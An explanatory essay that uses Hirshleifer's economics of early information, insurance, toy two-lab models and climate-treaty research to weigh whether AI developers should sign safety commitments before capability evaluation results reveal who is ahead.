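# Agreeing AI safety commitments before capability evaluation results are known

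## What is the claim, and what must be known to judge it?

Homeowners buy insurance because they would rather pay a small premium every year than run even a slight risk of losing the house. Insurers sell it because the premiums from many houses more than cover the losses on the few that burn. The deal works only while neither side knows what will happen, because nobody will insure a house that lightning has already struck, and an owner who knew the lightning would miss would not buy cover. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out in 1971 how information that arrives too early can prevent deals like this one, and writers on AI have since asked whether the same could happen among the companies and states that develop it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about the world after AI matches people at nearly all mental work, uses the same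 lightning example and concludes that some deals must come "early or never".

The claim is that AI developers should agree on safety measures before they learn the results of the tests that will show which of them is ahead, because a developer that knows it is ahead has less reason to sign. They should also make the agreement binding after the results arrive, because the developer that is ahead will then have the most reason to leave.

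The claim combines two separate ideas, signing commitments early and making them binding. Developers could sign early and abandon their commitments at the first unwelcome result, and a government could impose strict rules on every developer long after all the results were public. An argument for signing early therefore does not show that the commitments will hold. If anything, the two ideas conflict, because the more a result matters, the more there is to gain by signing before it is known, and the more somebody will regret having signed.

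### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, including dangerous things such as cyberattacks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the kind of safety promise discussed below, described the range of such tests in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In the ideal test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, testers would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Because nobody can run that experiment, testers can instead use a harmless task of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick.

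A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from being able to guide a novice through making the weapon, but passing them doesn't show that it is close. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Even these tests can mislead, because testers who prompt a model badly will underrate it, and a model that has memorised similar problems will look better than it is. The comparison with insurance is a little strained here, since a dangerous capability is harder to verify than a house fire.

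Developers test their own models, and so do outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and the security company Irregular has published a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

These testers can reach different findings about the same model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra breaking out of a hardened browser and taking full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit high-impact flaws but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, and both findings may be right. Still, companies that agreed to stop when a model could defeat "hardened targets" would have to settle in advance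 whose test will count.

The developer normally sees a result first, since it has the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that tests over the previous few days had shown a large advance in Astra's cyber abilities. It had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the most serious level in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also promised tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations, which had not yet taken place.

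"Before the results are known" can mean a much later date for everyone else than for the developer. An outside evaluator that gets early access usually cannot share what it learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) restricts details of unreleased models, including their capabilities, to the researchers who work on them directly. Rivals tend to find out last. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that companies may treat even a model's expected capability as commercially sensitive, because it could give competitors insight into performance and costs.

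One test can show both who is ahead and how dangerous the technology has become. AISI gives models from different companies the same cyber tasks, with the same limit on how much text a model may process. It then estimates the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that each model completes 80% of the time. The results since late 2024 show the danger growing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, this task length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months made three months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

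In a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, that difference would be weak evidence by itself that Mythos Preview is ahead, but a rival's managers would certainly notice it.

Evaluation results can contain news about standing, which shows which developer is ahead, and news about danger, which shows how large a risk all parties share. A company that learns it is ahead may become less willing to sign an agreement, while one that learns the technology is more dangerous than it had thought may become more willing. Some results are mostly news about danger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never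 succeeded. This is a clear warning about danger, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI leads its rivals until AISI tests other companies' models, which it expects to do.

### Company policies and agreements among companies

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with a delay if they are not. The threshold is the level of capability at which the safeguards become required. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's example, a model reaches the threshold when it can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, for someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

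Once a model reaches that threshold, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model until it can.

Karnofsky's case for making these promises early is that people with different expectations about the future can all have reason to sign. People who expect the dangerous capability soon can sign because they think the promise will soon produce safeguards. People who expect it much later, or never, can sign because they think the promise will cost them little more than the tests. This differs from the insurance argument for Forethought's deals, where the parties can have identical beliefs about the odds and sign because they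 dislike the gamble. An early promise is also practical, because strong safeguards take a long time to build and a company that knows its threshold can start hiring.

Most existing if-then commitments are policies that companies have adopted for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve provide for updating the policy later. When OpenAI found that Astra had reached the top level in its policy, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, but no rival had to slow down in return.

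In an agreement among companies, one company accepts a limit in exchange for another accepting one too. Only an exchange can fail in the way that insurance fails, because it needs the other side's consent. A company can adopt a policy of its own regardless of what it or its rivals know, though the next result may well tempt it to drop the policy.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, fall in between. The companies made their promises together, but each promised to define its own thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. That is closer to sixteen parallel policies than to a trade. Karnofsky's primer also suggests an escape clause that would let a company stop keeping its promise if a rival that made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. One company's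 restraint would then depend on what others do, but the others would not be obliged to do anything.

A real exchange between competitors must also comply with competition law. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) says that both safety initiatives and arrangements to pool compute, the processing power that AI requires, call for antitrust guardrails, while accepting that such collaborations can promote competition. Belfield thinks companies can reduce the legal risk by passing sensitive information through a third party or a government process instead of directly to one another.

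### The price of a gamble

The insurance argument works only if the parties are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists represent this with a utility function, a rule for how much a party values each amount of money. For a risk-averse party, each extra unit of money adds less value than the one before. The square root is a simple example of such a function.

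Suppose a developer has an even chance of ending up with 100 units or 25, an average of 62.5. Its utility is √100 = 10 in the first case and √25 = 5 in the second, so the gamble has an expected utility of 7.5. A sure amount of 7.5² = 56.25 units has the same utility. This is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a party values exactly as much as the gamble. The developer would give up as much as 6.25 units of its average return to avoid the risk.

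Two such developers, one of which will get 100 and the other 25, could agree beforehand to split the total of 125. Each would then have a sure 62.5 instead of a gamble worth 56.25 to it. The deal creates no new wealth, so the whole gain comes from removing the risk.

The size of that gain depends heavily on the utility function. Forethought imagines two great powers, each with an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of future resources or only 1. It assumes they have logarithmic utility, so every doubling of resources is worth the same to them. Each power would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, and a guaranteed 5,000 is fifty times that amount. With square-root utility, the gamble is worth about 2,550 guaranteed units, so 5,000 is only about twice as much. A party that cares only about the average outcome gains nothing from the deal.

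Nobody has established which of these describes an AI company. Its founders may fear losing everything, but an investor with equal stakes in two rivals gets the same share of the winnings whichever one wins, without needing a contract.

### What the claim needs

The claim holds only if the parties are unsure who will lead, they have something to gain by agreeing, and there is a way to make the loser keep the bargain.

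Two sides that are unsure who will win may both accept an equal split even if their odds are uneven. In Forethought's example, the difference between winning and losing is so large that both powers would accept an equal split even if one had up to a roughly 92% chance of winning. With smaller stakes, 100 for winning and 25 for losing, and square-root utility, a developer that puts its own chance above about 58% does better to refuse an equal split, although it might still accept a larger share. Modest news about its standing could end that negotiation, or at least reopen the terms.

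When parties agree on how to divide money, the gain is easy to see because the lucky one pays the unlucky one. A promise to delay a dangerous model transfers no money, but it may reduce a danger that every party shares, and a company could want that even if it knew it was ahead. It is therefore an open question whether safety promises require uncertainty, as insurance does, and much of the case for signing before results are known depends on the answer.

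The developer that wins the race loses from this bargain, because it signed away part of its lead before knowing it would have one. Forethought expects that a great power in that position would have a strong reason to defect, and that no higher authority could enforce the deal. Companies are subject to courts and governments, but Karnofsky warned in 2024 against expecting voluntary commitments to keep them from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He thought that would require regulation, probably with international coordination.

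## How can early information destroy a deal that everyone wanted?

Developers A and B are the two from the earlier example, each with square-root utility. One will end up with 100 units and the other with 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. Without a contract, each has an expected utility of 7.5. If they agree to split the total equally, each gets 62.5 units, which has a utility of √62.5, or about 7.91, so both sign. Economists call this risk-sharing, an agreement in which whoever turns out lucky compensates whoever turns out unlucky.

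Now suppose a test shows, before anyone has signed, that A will get the 100. A refuses to sign, because its utility is 10 if it keeps everything and 7.91 if it splits. B would gladly sign, since the split would raise its utility from 5 to 7.91, but it can't persuade A even with a side payment, meaning money or some other benefit offered to make an agreement worthwhile. A will sign only if it ends up with at least 100 of the 125 units, which leaves B with at most the 25 it already has. The contract originally removed a risk that both parties disliked, but the test has already resolved that risk, so the contract would now only move resources from A to B.

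If A wants something B owns outside the 125 units, they could still trade, but that would be a different deal, which the test result did not prevent.

The test destroyed no resources, and it made A richer than the contract would have. The harm is visible only from before the test, when neither party knew which of them it would favour. If the result comes first, each party is equally likely to be the lucky one that refuses the contract or the unlucky one that is refused, so each has an expected utility of 7.5. If they sign first, each has an expected utility of 7.91. Each would therefore give up as much as 6.25 units, or 12.5 between them, to delay the result until they had signed. Economists use the term "Hirshleifer effect" for the loss of risk-sharing that occurs when the outcome becomes known before the parties have contracted.

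Most tests leave some doubt. If both parties believe after the test that A will lead with probability p, A's certainty equivalent is (5 + 5p)² and B's is (10 − 5p)². Subtracting both from 125 leaves 50p(1 − p), the most that a contract can still add.

| Chance that A leads | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left to gain from a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.25 | 56.25 | 12.5 |
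| 80% | 81 | 36 | 8 |
| 90% | 90.25 | 30.25 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 25 | 0 |

At 80% the two can still make a deal, for instance one that guarantees A 85 units and B 40, but they would have done better to sign before the test. If the test was equally likely to favour either of them, each had an even chance of getting 85 or 40, for an expected utility of about 7.77. That is better than 7.5 but worse than the 7.91 from signing early. An unclear result still allows a deal but changes its terms, and getting the worse terms is another risk the parties could have insured against by signing before the test.

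### Hirshleifer's corn

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) is mainly about research and patents. Economists generally thought that inventors do too little research, because other people capture much of the benefit. Hirshleifer described an opposing incentive to do too much. Someone who learns something first can profit from it at other people's expense, and so may spend a lot of money to get it even if the knowledge is of no use to society.

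The paper distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what everyone will find out in due course, such as next year's weather. Discovery is learning something that would stay unknown unless someone investigated it, such as whether an alloy with an extremely high melting point is possible. A capability evaluation can supply either. Customers and rivals will soon learn which developer has the better model, so a test that shows this now gives foreknowledge. A dangerous ability that nobody has thought to look for may stay hidden for a long time, so a test that finds it is closer to a discovery.

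Hirshleifer also separates private information, which one person has, from public information, which everyone has. A small model of a farming community shows why this matters. Everyone has 100 units of corn today. Next year's harvest will be either good, with probability 0.6, giving everyone 200 units, or poor, with probability 0.4, giving everyone 80. People have logarithmic utility and care as much about next year as today.

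They can also trade claims, each of which entitles the holder to a unit of corn next year if the harvest turns out a particular way. The idea comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s treated such claims as goods that people could trade to share risk. In this model, the price of a claim in today's corn is the probability of the harvest times the ratio of today's corn to next year's. A good-harvest claim costs 0.6 × 100/200 = 0.3 units, and a poor-harvest claim costs 0.4 × 100/80 = 0.5 units. Nobody trades at those prices, because everyone has the same corn, tastes and beliefs.

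Suppose that one farmer secretly learns for certain that the harvest will be good. The farmer's 80 poor-harvest claims are now worthless, but because nobody else knows that, the farmer can still sell them for 40 units of today's corn. That buys 133.3 good-harvest claims, so the farmer will eat 333.3 units next year instead of 200. If the secret news is that the harvest will be poor, the farmer sells 200 good-harvest claims for 60 units, buys 120 poor-harvest claims, and eats 200 units instead of 80. Averaged over the two possibilities, a private forecast is worth about as much to the farmer as doubling next year's corn.

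A farmer who knows that the harvest will be good can gain even more by speculating. The farmer's total wealth, counting today's corn and both kinds of claim, is 200 units. The farmer can put all of it into good-harvest claims at 0.3 and then tell everyone that the harvest will be good. The price of those claims rises to 0.5, which raises the farmer's wealth to 333.3 units.

Suppose instead that an outsider tells the whole community at once what the harvest will be, before anyone has traded. The price of a good-harvest claim rises to 0.5 and the price of a poor-harvest claim falls to zero, but the farmers still have no reason to trade with one another. They eat 100 units this year and 200 next year, as they would have without the news. Hirshleifer's answer to how much the community should pay the outsider for the news is "None at all!" The informed farmer profited entirely at the neighbours'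 expense, which is impossible when everyone has the information.

The announcement neither helps nor harms this community. A poor harvest is equally poor for all its members, so they had no risk to share.

Hirshleifer reached a stronger result for people who start with different holdings, as A and B do. News of a good harvest makes people who own mostly good-harvest claims richer and people who own mostly poor-harvest claims poorer. Nobody knows beforehand what the announcement will be, so in addition to the risk of the harvest itself, people face the risk that their holdings will lose their market value before they can sell. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the outcome before trading. For A and B, that payment is at most 12.5 units.

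The case for signing early rests on this result about differing holdings. The more famous conclusion, "None at all!", would show only that getting results early wastes effort, which developers could accept.

### Before the contract or after it

The harm depends on when the announcement comes. Hirshleifer compared an announcement made before trading opens with one made after people have traded to the positions they want. Once people have traded, what they started with no longer matters, and on balance they have no reason to want the news or to fear it.

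If A and B sign the equal split on Monday and run the test on Tuesday, whichever is ahead pays the other 37.5 units, and both end up with 62.5. Publishing the result or running more tests won't change either party's utility from 7.91. The Hirshleifer effect is therefore a reason to contract before testing, and a developer that cited it to justify skipping an evaluation would have misunderstood it.

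Hirshleifer thought the harmless timing was the more realistic of the two, because people trade and learn continuously, and at any moment they have already adjusted to whatever is public. This describes a grain market reasonably well but fits AI developers badly. They have no market in which to trade claims on who will lead, and two companies that have never signed an agreement with each other are like traders whose market has not yet opened. Developers do learn continuously, though. They have been publishing test scores for years, so the most they can do now is sign before the next results arrive. How much they stand to gain from that depends on how far earlier results have already shifted the odds.

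### What early information is good for

In the example so far, nobody can affect whether the corn grows. Hirshleifer also considered a world in which people can affect the harvest, and there public information has real value.

Suppose that each farmer can give up one unit of today's corn to produce an extra 2.5 units next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come in a good harvest or a poor one, somewhat like choosing between seed for wet weather and seed for dry. At the original prices, the extra corn is worth 1.25 units of today's corn in a poor harvest but only 0.75 in a good one, so everyone prepares for a poor harvest. If the harvest turns out to be good, the investment is wasted.

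A public forecast of a good harvest raises the value of the good-harvest investment to 1.25, so all the farmers switch to it and get 202.5 units next year instead of 200. A farmer who alone knew the forecast would not switch, because it would still be more profitable to prepare for the poor harvest and sell the resulting claims at the old price to neighbours who didn't know the claims were worthless. In this example, the forecast improves the outcome only if it becomes public.

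Hirshleifer accepted that this gain has to be weighed against the lost insurance. Suppose that an early test result would let A and B use their resources better, and raise what each ends up with by the same percentage. Without a contract, a gain of about 11% would make up for the lost insurance, since 56.25 × 1.11 is roughly 62.5. If the gain is larger than that, they are better off having the result early even though it ruins the deal.

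They would be better off still if they signed first and then ran the test, because they would get both the insurance and the improvement. They have to choose between the two only when the test can't wait for the contract, which may happen often with AI. A developer that suspects its new model can break into well-defended networks needs to know now, because it has to decide whether to release the model and how much to spend on security.

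Hirshleifer concluded only that where people produce as well as trade, they may or may not invest too much in information. *Hirshleifer on the Private and Social Value of Information*, an essay on the economics blog Uneasy Money, goes further than his paper supports, inferring that gathering information almost certainly costs society more than it brings in.

### What later theory added

Hirshleifer's paper sketched the harm in a few paragraphs. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, showed more generally that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy has a "representative agent", meaning that its members together demand the same claims as one imaginary person who owned everything. A and B meet this condition because they have the same beliefs and the same square-root utility.

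An imaginary person who owned both companies would receive 125 units whichever of them led, and so would be indifferent to the test result, while A and B would each have paid to delay it. Economists often use such an imaginary person to judge whether a policy is good, but Schlee warned that this can badly misstate the effect of better information, including in economies with production. An analyst who asked only whether early test results make the AI industry as a whole richer or poorer could make the same mistake.

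Both of these results concern markets in which people can trade a claim on every possible outcome. Arrow had stressed that real markets fall well short of this, and Gottardi and Rahi (2012) studied such incomplete markets in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*. They found that early news still reduces the scope for insurance, but if some uncertainty remains, the news also helps people fit their few available contracts more closely to that uncertainty. Gottardi and Rahi call this benefit the Blackwell effect, after the statistician David Blackwell.

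In their example, two people face two separate shocks, each of which helps one person and hurts the other by the same amount. They have only two assets to trade. Announcing one shock in advance prevents them from insuring against it but may make it easier to insure against the other. Whether they gain or lose depends on which shock is announced. More generally, when markets are incomplete enough, some changes in information leave everyone better off and others leave everyone worse off.

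This weakens the case for always signing before results are known. Nobody can write a clause for every ability a model might turn out to have, so an agreement between AI developers is closer to a market with two assets than to one with a claim on every outcome. Learning from a result which abilities to write clauses about could be worth more to the parties than the insurance they would lose.

Banking supervisors face a version of this problem when they decide how much to publish from stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, found that publishing can destroy banks' opportunities to share risk, but that in some cases banks will not share risk at all unless the regulator discloses something. Depending on the case, the best policy may be to publish everything, nothing, only whether a bank is above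 a cutoff, or something more complicated. A government institute that tests AI models has similar choices. Reporting only whether a model is above or below a threshold may be enough for an if-then commitment, while revealing much less about who is ahead than a full table of scores would.

Douglas Diamond made a more favourable case for openness in *Optimal Release of Information by Firms* (1985). If a company publishes nothing, many of its investors will pay to investigate it, each repeating the others' work. Diamond showed that a company can make all its shareholders better off by committing to a policy of disclosure, because they save the cost of investigating and share risk better when their information differs less. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's argument, because without public information the investors in Diamond's model would each have found out something privately, whereas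 A and B would have known nothing. Diamond's company also chooses its policy before it knows whether the news will be good.

### What the argument assumes

The parties must be risk-averse, since otherwise they have no insurance for early news to destroy.

They must also roughly agree about the odds. Suppose A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of leading. They can't both be right, but it would be unsurprising if people who run AI companies overrated their own chances. Each would then value its gamble at (5 + 5 × 0.7)² = 72.25 units. Together they would want at least 144.5 units to sign for a fixed share, and there are only 125, so they would fail to agree on a fixed split even without any test result. A public test that brought both of them back to even odds would make the deal possible.

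Hirshleifer expected people who disagree like this to demand too much public information, and used horse racing to explain why. Suppose a race costs $100 to run and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of having the fastest horse expects to win $90 in bets, which isn't enough to pay for the race. But several owners who are each sure of having the fastest horse will happily split the cost. In the same way, rival developers who each expect to come first may be eager for a public comparison and see no reason to sign anything before it.

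Finally, the contract must be enforceable. Signing on Monday protects B on Tuesday only if A hands over the 37.5 units. If A can keep all 100, both parties have an expected utility of 7.5, the same as if they had not signed early.

When enforcement is weak, news can also damage a deal after the parties have signed it. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015), in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing*, studied countries that insure one another against bad years, with no authority to enforce the contracts. Each year a country sees its income, receives a public and a private signal about the next year's, and only then decides whether to stay. If it leaves, it lives on its own income from then on. A country that expects a good year has less reason to stay, so better signals put pressure on an existing deal.

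Denderski and Stoltenberg nevertheless found that better public information can improve such a deal if the countries already have precise private information, because the public information makes it harder for them to hide how willing they are to share. In their calibrated model, better public data about developing countries was worth a permanent rise in consumption of up to 0.83% for those countries and up to 0.26% for industrial ones.

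Even early news about a risk that everyone shares can weaken such a deal. In *Policy Announcements and Welfare* (2013), Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg modelled households that insure one another against personal misfortune, in a deal that lasts only as long as each of them wants to stay in it. When a government announces in advance how a risk they all share will turn out, such as its own choice of policy, the announcement changes the households' incentives to insure one another, and the best deal they can sustain becomes riskier. The households can't insure against the shared risk anyway, so the harm comes from making their promise to cover one another's personal misfortunes harder to keep.

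## When does the argument apply to safety promises among AI developers?

Unlike an insurance payment, a promise to delay a dangerous AI model can benefit both parties, including the one that delays. Whether a developer would still sign after learning that it is ahead depends on how much it would lose by delaying and how much the delay would reduce the danger.

### A model with two labs

The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Two AI labs, A and B, are both approaching a threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks. They are considering a deal in which the first to cross it will delay its AI model until adequate safeguards are in place. The delay costs that lab c, mostly in lost sales. It also lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt both labs, which is worth b to each. A crosses first with probability p, and without a deal neither lab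 would delay.

Lab A gains b whichever lab delays, but loses c only if it crosses first, which has probability p. Its expected gain from the deal is therefore b − pc, and lab B's is b − (1 − p)c. Each lab signs if its own expected gain is positive.

Suppose that b is 6 and c is 10. A signs if p, its chance of crossing first, is below 0.6, and B signs if p is above 0.4, so they can make a deal only while p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If p is 0.5, each lab expects to gain 1 from the deal. Once both labs know that A has crossed, A would lose 4 from the deal and B would gain 6, so A refuses.

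Each lab signs only to get the other's promise. A loses 4 by keeping its own promise if A crosses first, and gains 6 from B's promise if B crosses first. At even odds, signing therefore gains A 1 on average. Once the result shows that A crossed first, B's promise is worthless to A, so A no longer has a reason to sign.

This resembles the Hirshleifer effect but differs in two ways. The labs in this model care only about averages, so they have no use for insurance, yet early news still ruins their deal. The loss is also different. When two developers agreed to split 125 units, the split added nothing to the total. Here the two labs lose 10 from the delay and gain 12, so together they are 2 worse off if A refuses, and anyone else the disaster would have hurt is worse off too.

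In the model, B cannot release an equally dangerous AI system while A waits. If B could, A's delay would reduce the danger very little, so a real agreement would have to hold B to the same safeguards once B also crossed the capability threshold.

The argument also assumes that somebody uses the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Each month of safety research makes all later AI models less dangerous, but a slower lab also spends more months exposed to the AI models it already has. If nobody learns anything about safety during that time, slowing down raises the risk of catastrophe in Gan's calculations. In that case b is negative, and no lab should sign at any time.

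### Paying the leader

B gains 6 from the deal and A loses 4, so B can still get A to agree after the result by paying A between 4 and 6. If B pays 5, each lab gains 1, which is what each could have expected from signing early at even odds.

Payments also help when the odds are merely uneven. If A has an 80% chance of crossing first, it expects to lose 2 from the deal while B expects to gain 4, so any payment from B to A between 2 and 4 will satisfy both. The labs' combined gain is always 2b − c, or 2, whatever the odds. Labs that can pay each other can therefore make the deal at any time, although A can demand more once it knows it is ahead. Signing before the result is essential only where payments are illegal or impractical.

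The labs could also agree in advance that whichever crosses second will pay 5 to the other. Each would then gain 1 no matter which crossed first, so neither would care about the odds, and news about which lab was ahead could not spoil the negotiation.

Labs might not manage to arrange a payment for delay. Competition law may forbid a company from paying a rival to keep a product off the market, and the lab that is behind, which would have to pay, may have less money. A lab that expects to be paid for delaying also has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous its AI model is. If the payment is more than 5, the deal rewards a lab for reaching the threshold first.

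A government could pay instead, since the public also benefits from a lower risk. When b is 4, the two labs together lose 2 more from the delay than they gain, but a government that valued the public's added safety at more than 2 could reasonably pay them the difference.

### News about danger

A test result may also change b by showing that the technology is more or less dangerous than the labs had thought. In the following table, c stays at 10.

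| Benefit of the delay to each lab (b) | Each lab's expected gain before the result, at even odds | Leader's gain after the result | Both labs' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −6 | −2 |
| 6 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 14 |

If b is 4, the labs cannot agree at any odds. If a test then shows that the danger is greater and b rises to 6, a deal becomes possible. If b exceeds 10, even the leader signs after the result, because it values its own safety more than the sales it loses. News about which lab will cross first can also make a deal possible if it brings uneven odds closer to even, for example by lowering A's chance from 70% to 50% when b is 6. But if the labs already agree that the odds are even and cannot pay each other, this kind of news can only make a deal harder.

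Many evaluations provide both kinds of information at once. Suppose a result raises A's chance of crossing first to 75%. If b stays at 6, the deal fails. If the same result also raises b to 8, both labs still sign, because they can then agree whenever A's chance is between 20% and 80%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found similar ranges in a model where two firms sign no agreement. Each firm continually chooses how fast to develop its technology. A firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Safety advances at a constant speed g, on a scale where the top development speed is 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

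Whether the firms race or keep a slow pace depends on the rate of disaster that racing brings. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot keep a slow pace, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so a discovery that raised the disaster rate from 0.4 to 0.9 would make a slow pace possible but wouldn't guarantee it.

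In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader knows it is ahead and may still cooperate. In one example from the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and then both advance at the same pace as safety. The leader slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up. Against a rival that will always race, slowing down first is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing at once is worth 0.3448. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing whatever it expects the rival to do.

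This is a real objection to the claim that knowing who is ahead ruins cooperation. The leader in the two-lab model makes a single decision and has nothing further to gain from its rival, whereas the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model is affected by how its rival responds.

### The size of the lead

News about the labs' standing shows who leads and by how much. The size of the lead matters because a lab that is a year ahead may lose few customers by waiting three months. If this lowers c from 10 to 5, the leader still gains 1 from the deal after the result is known. Late signing is hardest when the lead is narrow, because a delay could easily erase it.

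Models of arms races support the same conclusion. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that states compete less when they learn that the gap in their capabilities is wide, but may cut corners on safety to win when they learn that it is narrow. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds that a state that is behind and not very capable will hold off on using a risky technology unless it catches up.

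In the two-lab model, the leader refuses the deal, but the lab that is behind may be more dangerous if there is no deal. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a personal risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose it more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead, and their position in the race mattered more than their attitude to risk. The experiment is weak evidence about who would join a deal, because participants had no contract to sign and the risk fell only on the person taking it. But it suggests that learning one is behind can itself lead to less safe development.

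### The same problem in climate treaties

Economists have studied a very similar question about climate treaties for decades. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) argues that countries form coalitions more easily when they are alike, and that they are more alike before they know how a problem will affect each of them. In its model, three countries all join a treaty if they negotiate before learning which of them will benefit most from cutting pollution. If they negotiate afterwards, at least one always stays out.

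*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) extends this to any number of countries. Like the two labs, the countries in the model care only about average payoffs. When there are four or more countries, three join the agreement if they don't yet know which will benefit most, but only two join if they do know. If they are instead unsure of the size of a benefit they all share equally, three join whether or not they learn it first, and the countries do better if they know it before deciding how much to cut emissions.

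The case closest to the labs' problem is one in which every country benefits equally but nobody knows whose cuts will be expensive. Without payments between countries, the best order is to join first, then learn the costs, then decide how much each member should cut. Learning the costs before joining reduces the membership from three to two. With payments, three countries join in either order and the results are equally good. These results assume that a country that joins before learning its costs stays in afterward.

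The treaty models don't match the AI case exactly, because every country in them cuts some pollution, whereas only one lab delays. Still, the treaty research supports the argument for signing early and its main qualification, that payments can achieve the same result.

### Choosing rules without knowing one's position

Philosophers and economists used the idea of people not knowing their own position to argue about fair rules long before anyone applied it to climate or AI. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that to judge a social arrangement impartially, people should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in it. A rational person choosing this way would prefer the arrangement with the highest average utility. In the two-lab model, this person would set p at 0.5 and accept the deal if b exceeded c/2, which is exactly when the delay benefits the two labs overall.

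The "veil of ignorance" in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) hides the odds as well. People behind it know neither their own talents and wealth nor how likely they are to end up in any position, and Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. If the lab that is behind is worse off than the leader, and would still be after a delay, this reasoning would favour the delay even with b at 1, when the labs lose 8 more from it than they gain. But Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which are very different from a deal between two companies.

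The people in James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, are more like AI developers. They are self-interested and know who they are, but have to choose rules for a long series of decisions without knowing how each will affect them. In one example, any resident of a town can order repairs to their own street, and everyone pays through property tax. Each resident orders too many repairs because they get the benefit and pay only a small part of the cost. A lab that releases a risky AI model is in much the same position, since it keeps the profit but bears only part of the danger.

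Residents will accept limits on everyone, including themselves, if they expect to pay for other people's streets more often than they order repairs. Buchanan and Tullock noticed that this reasoning fails for someone who can reasonably expect to be dictator, because that person has no such costs to fear. A lab confident of leading has a similar reason to refuse shared safety commitments.

The ignorance that Harsanyi and Rawls described is imaginary, so anyone can repeat their thought experiments after a test result and conclude that the leader ought to delay. But that conclusion gives a selfish leader no reason to agree. A developer's ignorance is real but partial. The developer knows its own staff, computing power and past scores, and has some idea of its rivals', so it rarely believes the odds are exactly even. With b at 6 and c at 10, a shift of only ten percentage points ends the deal.

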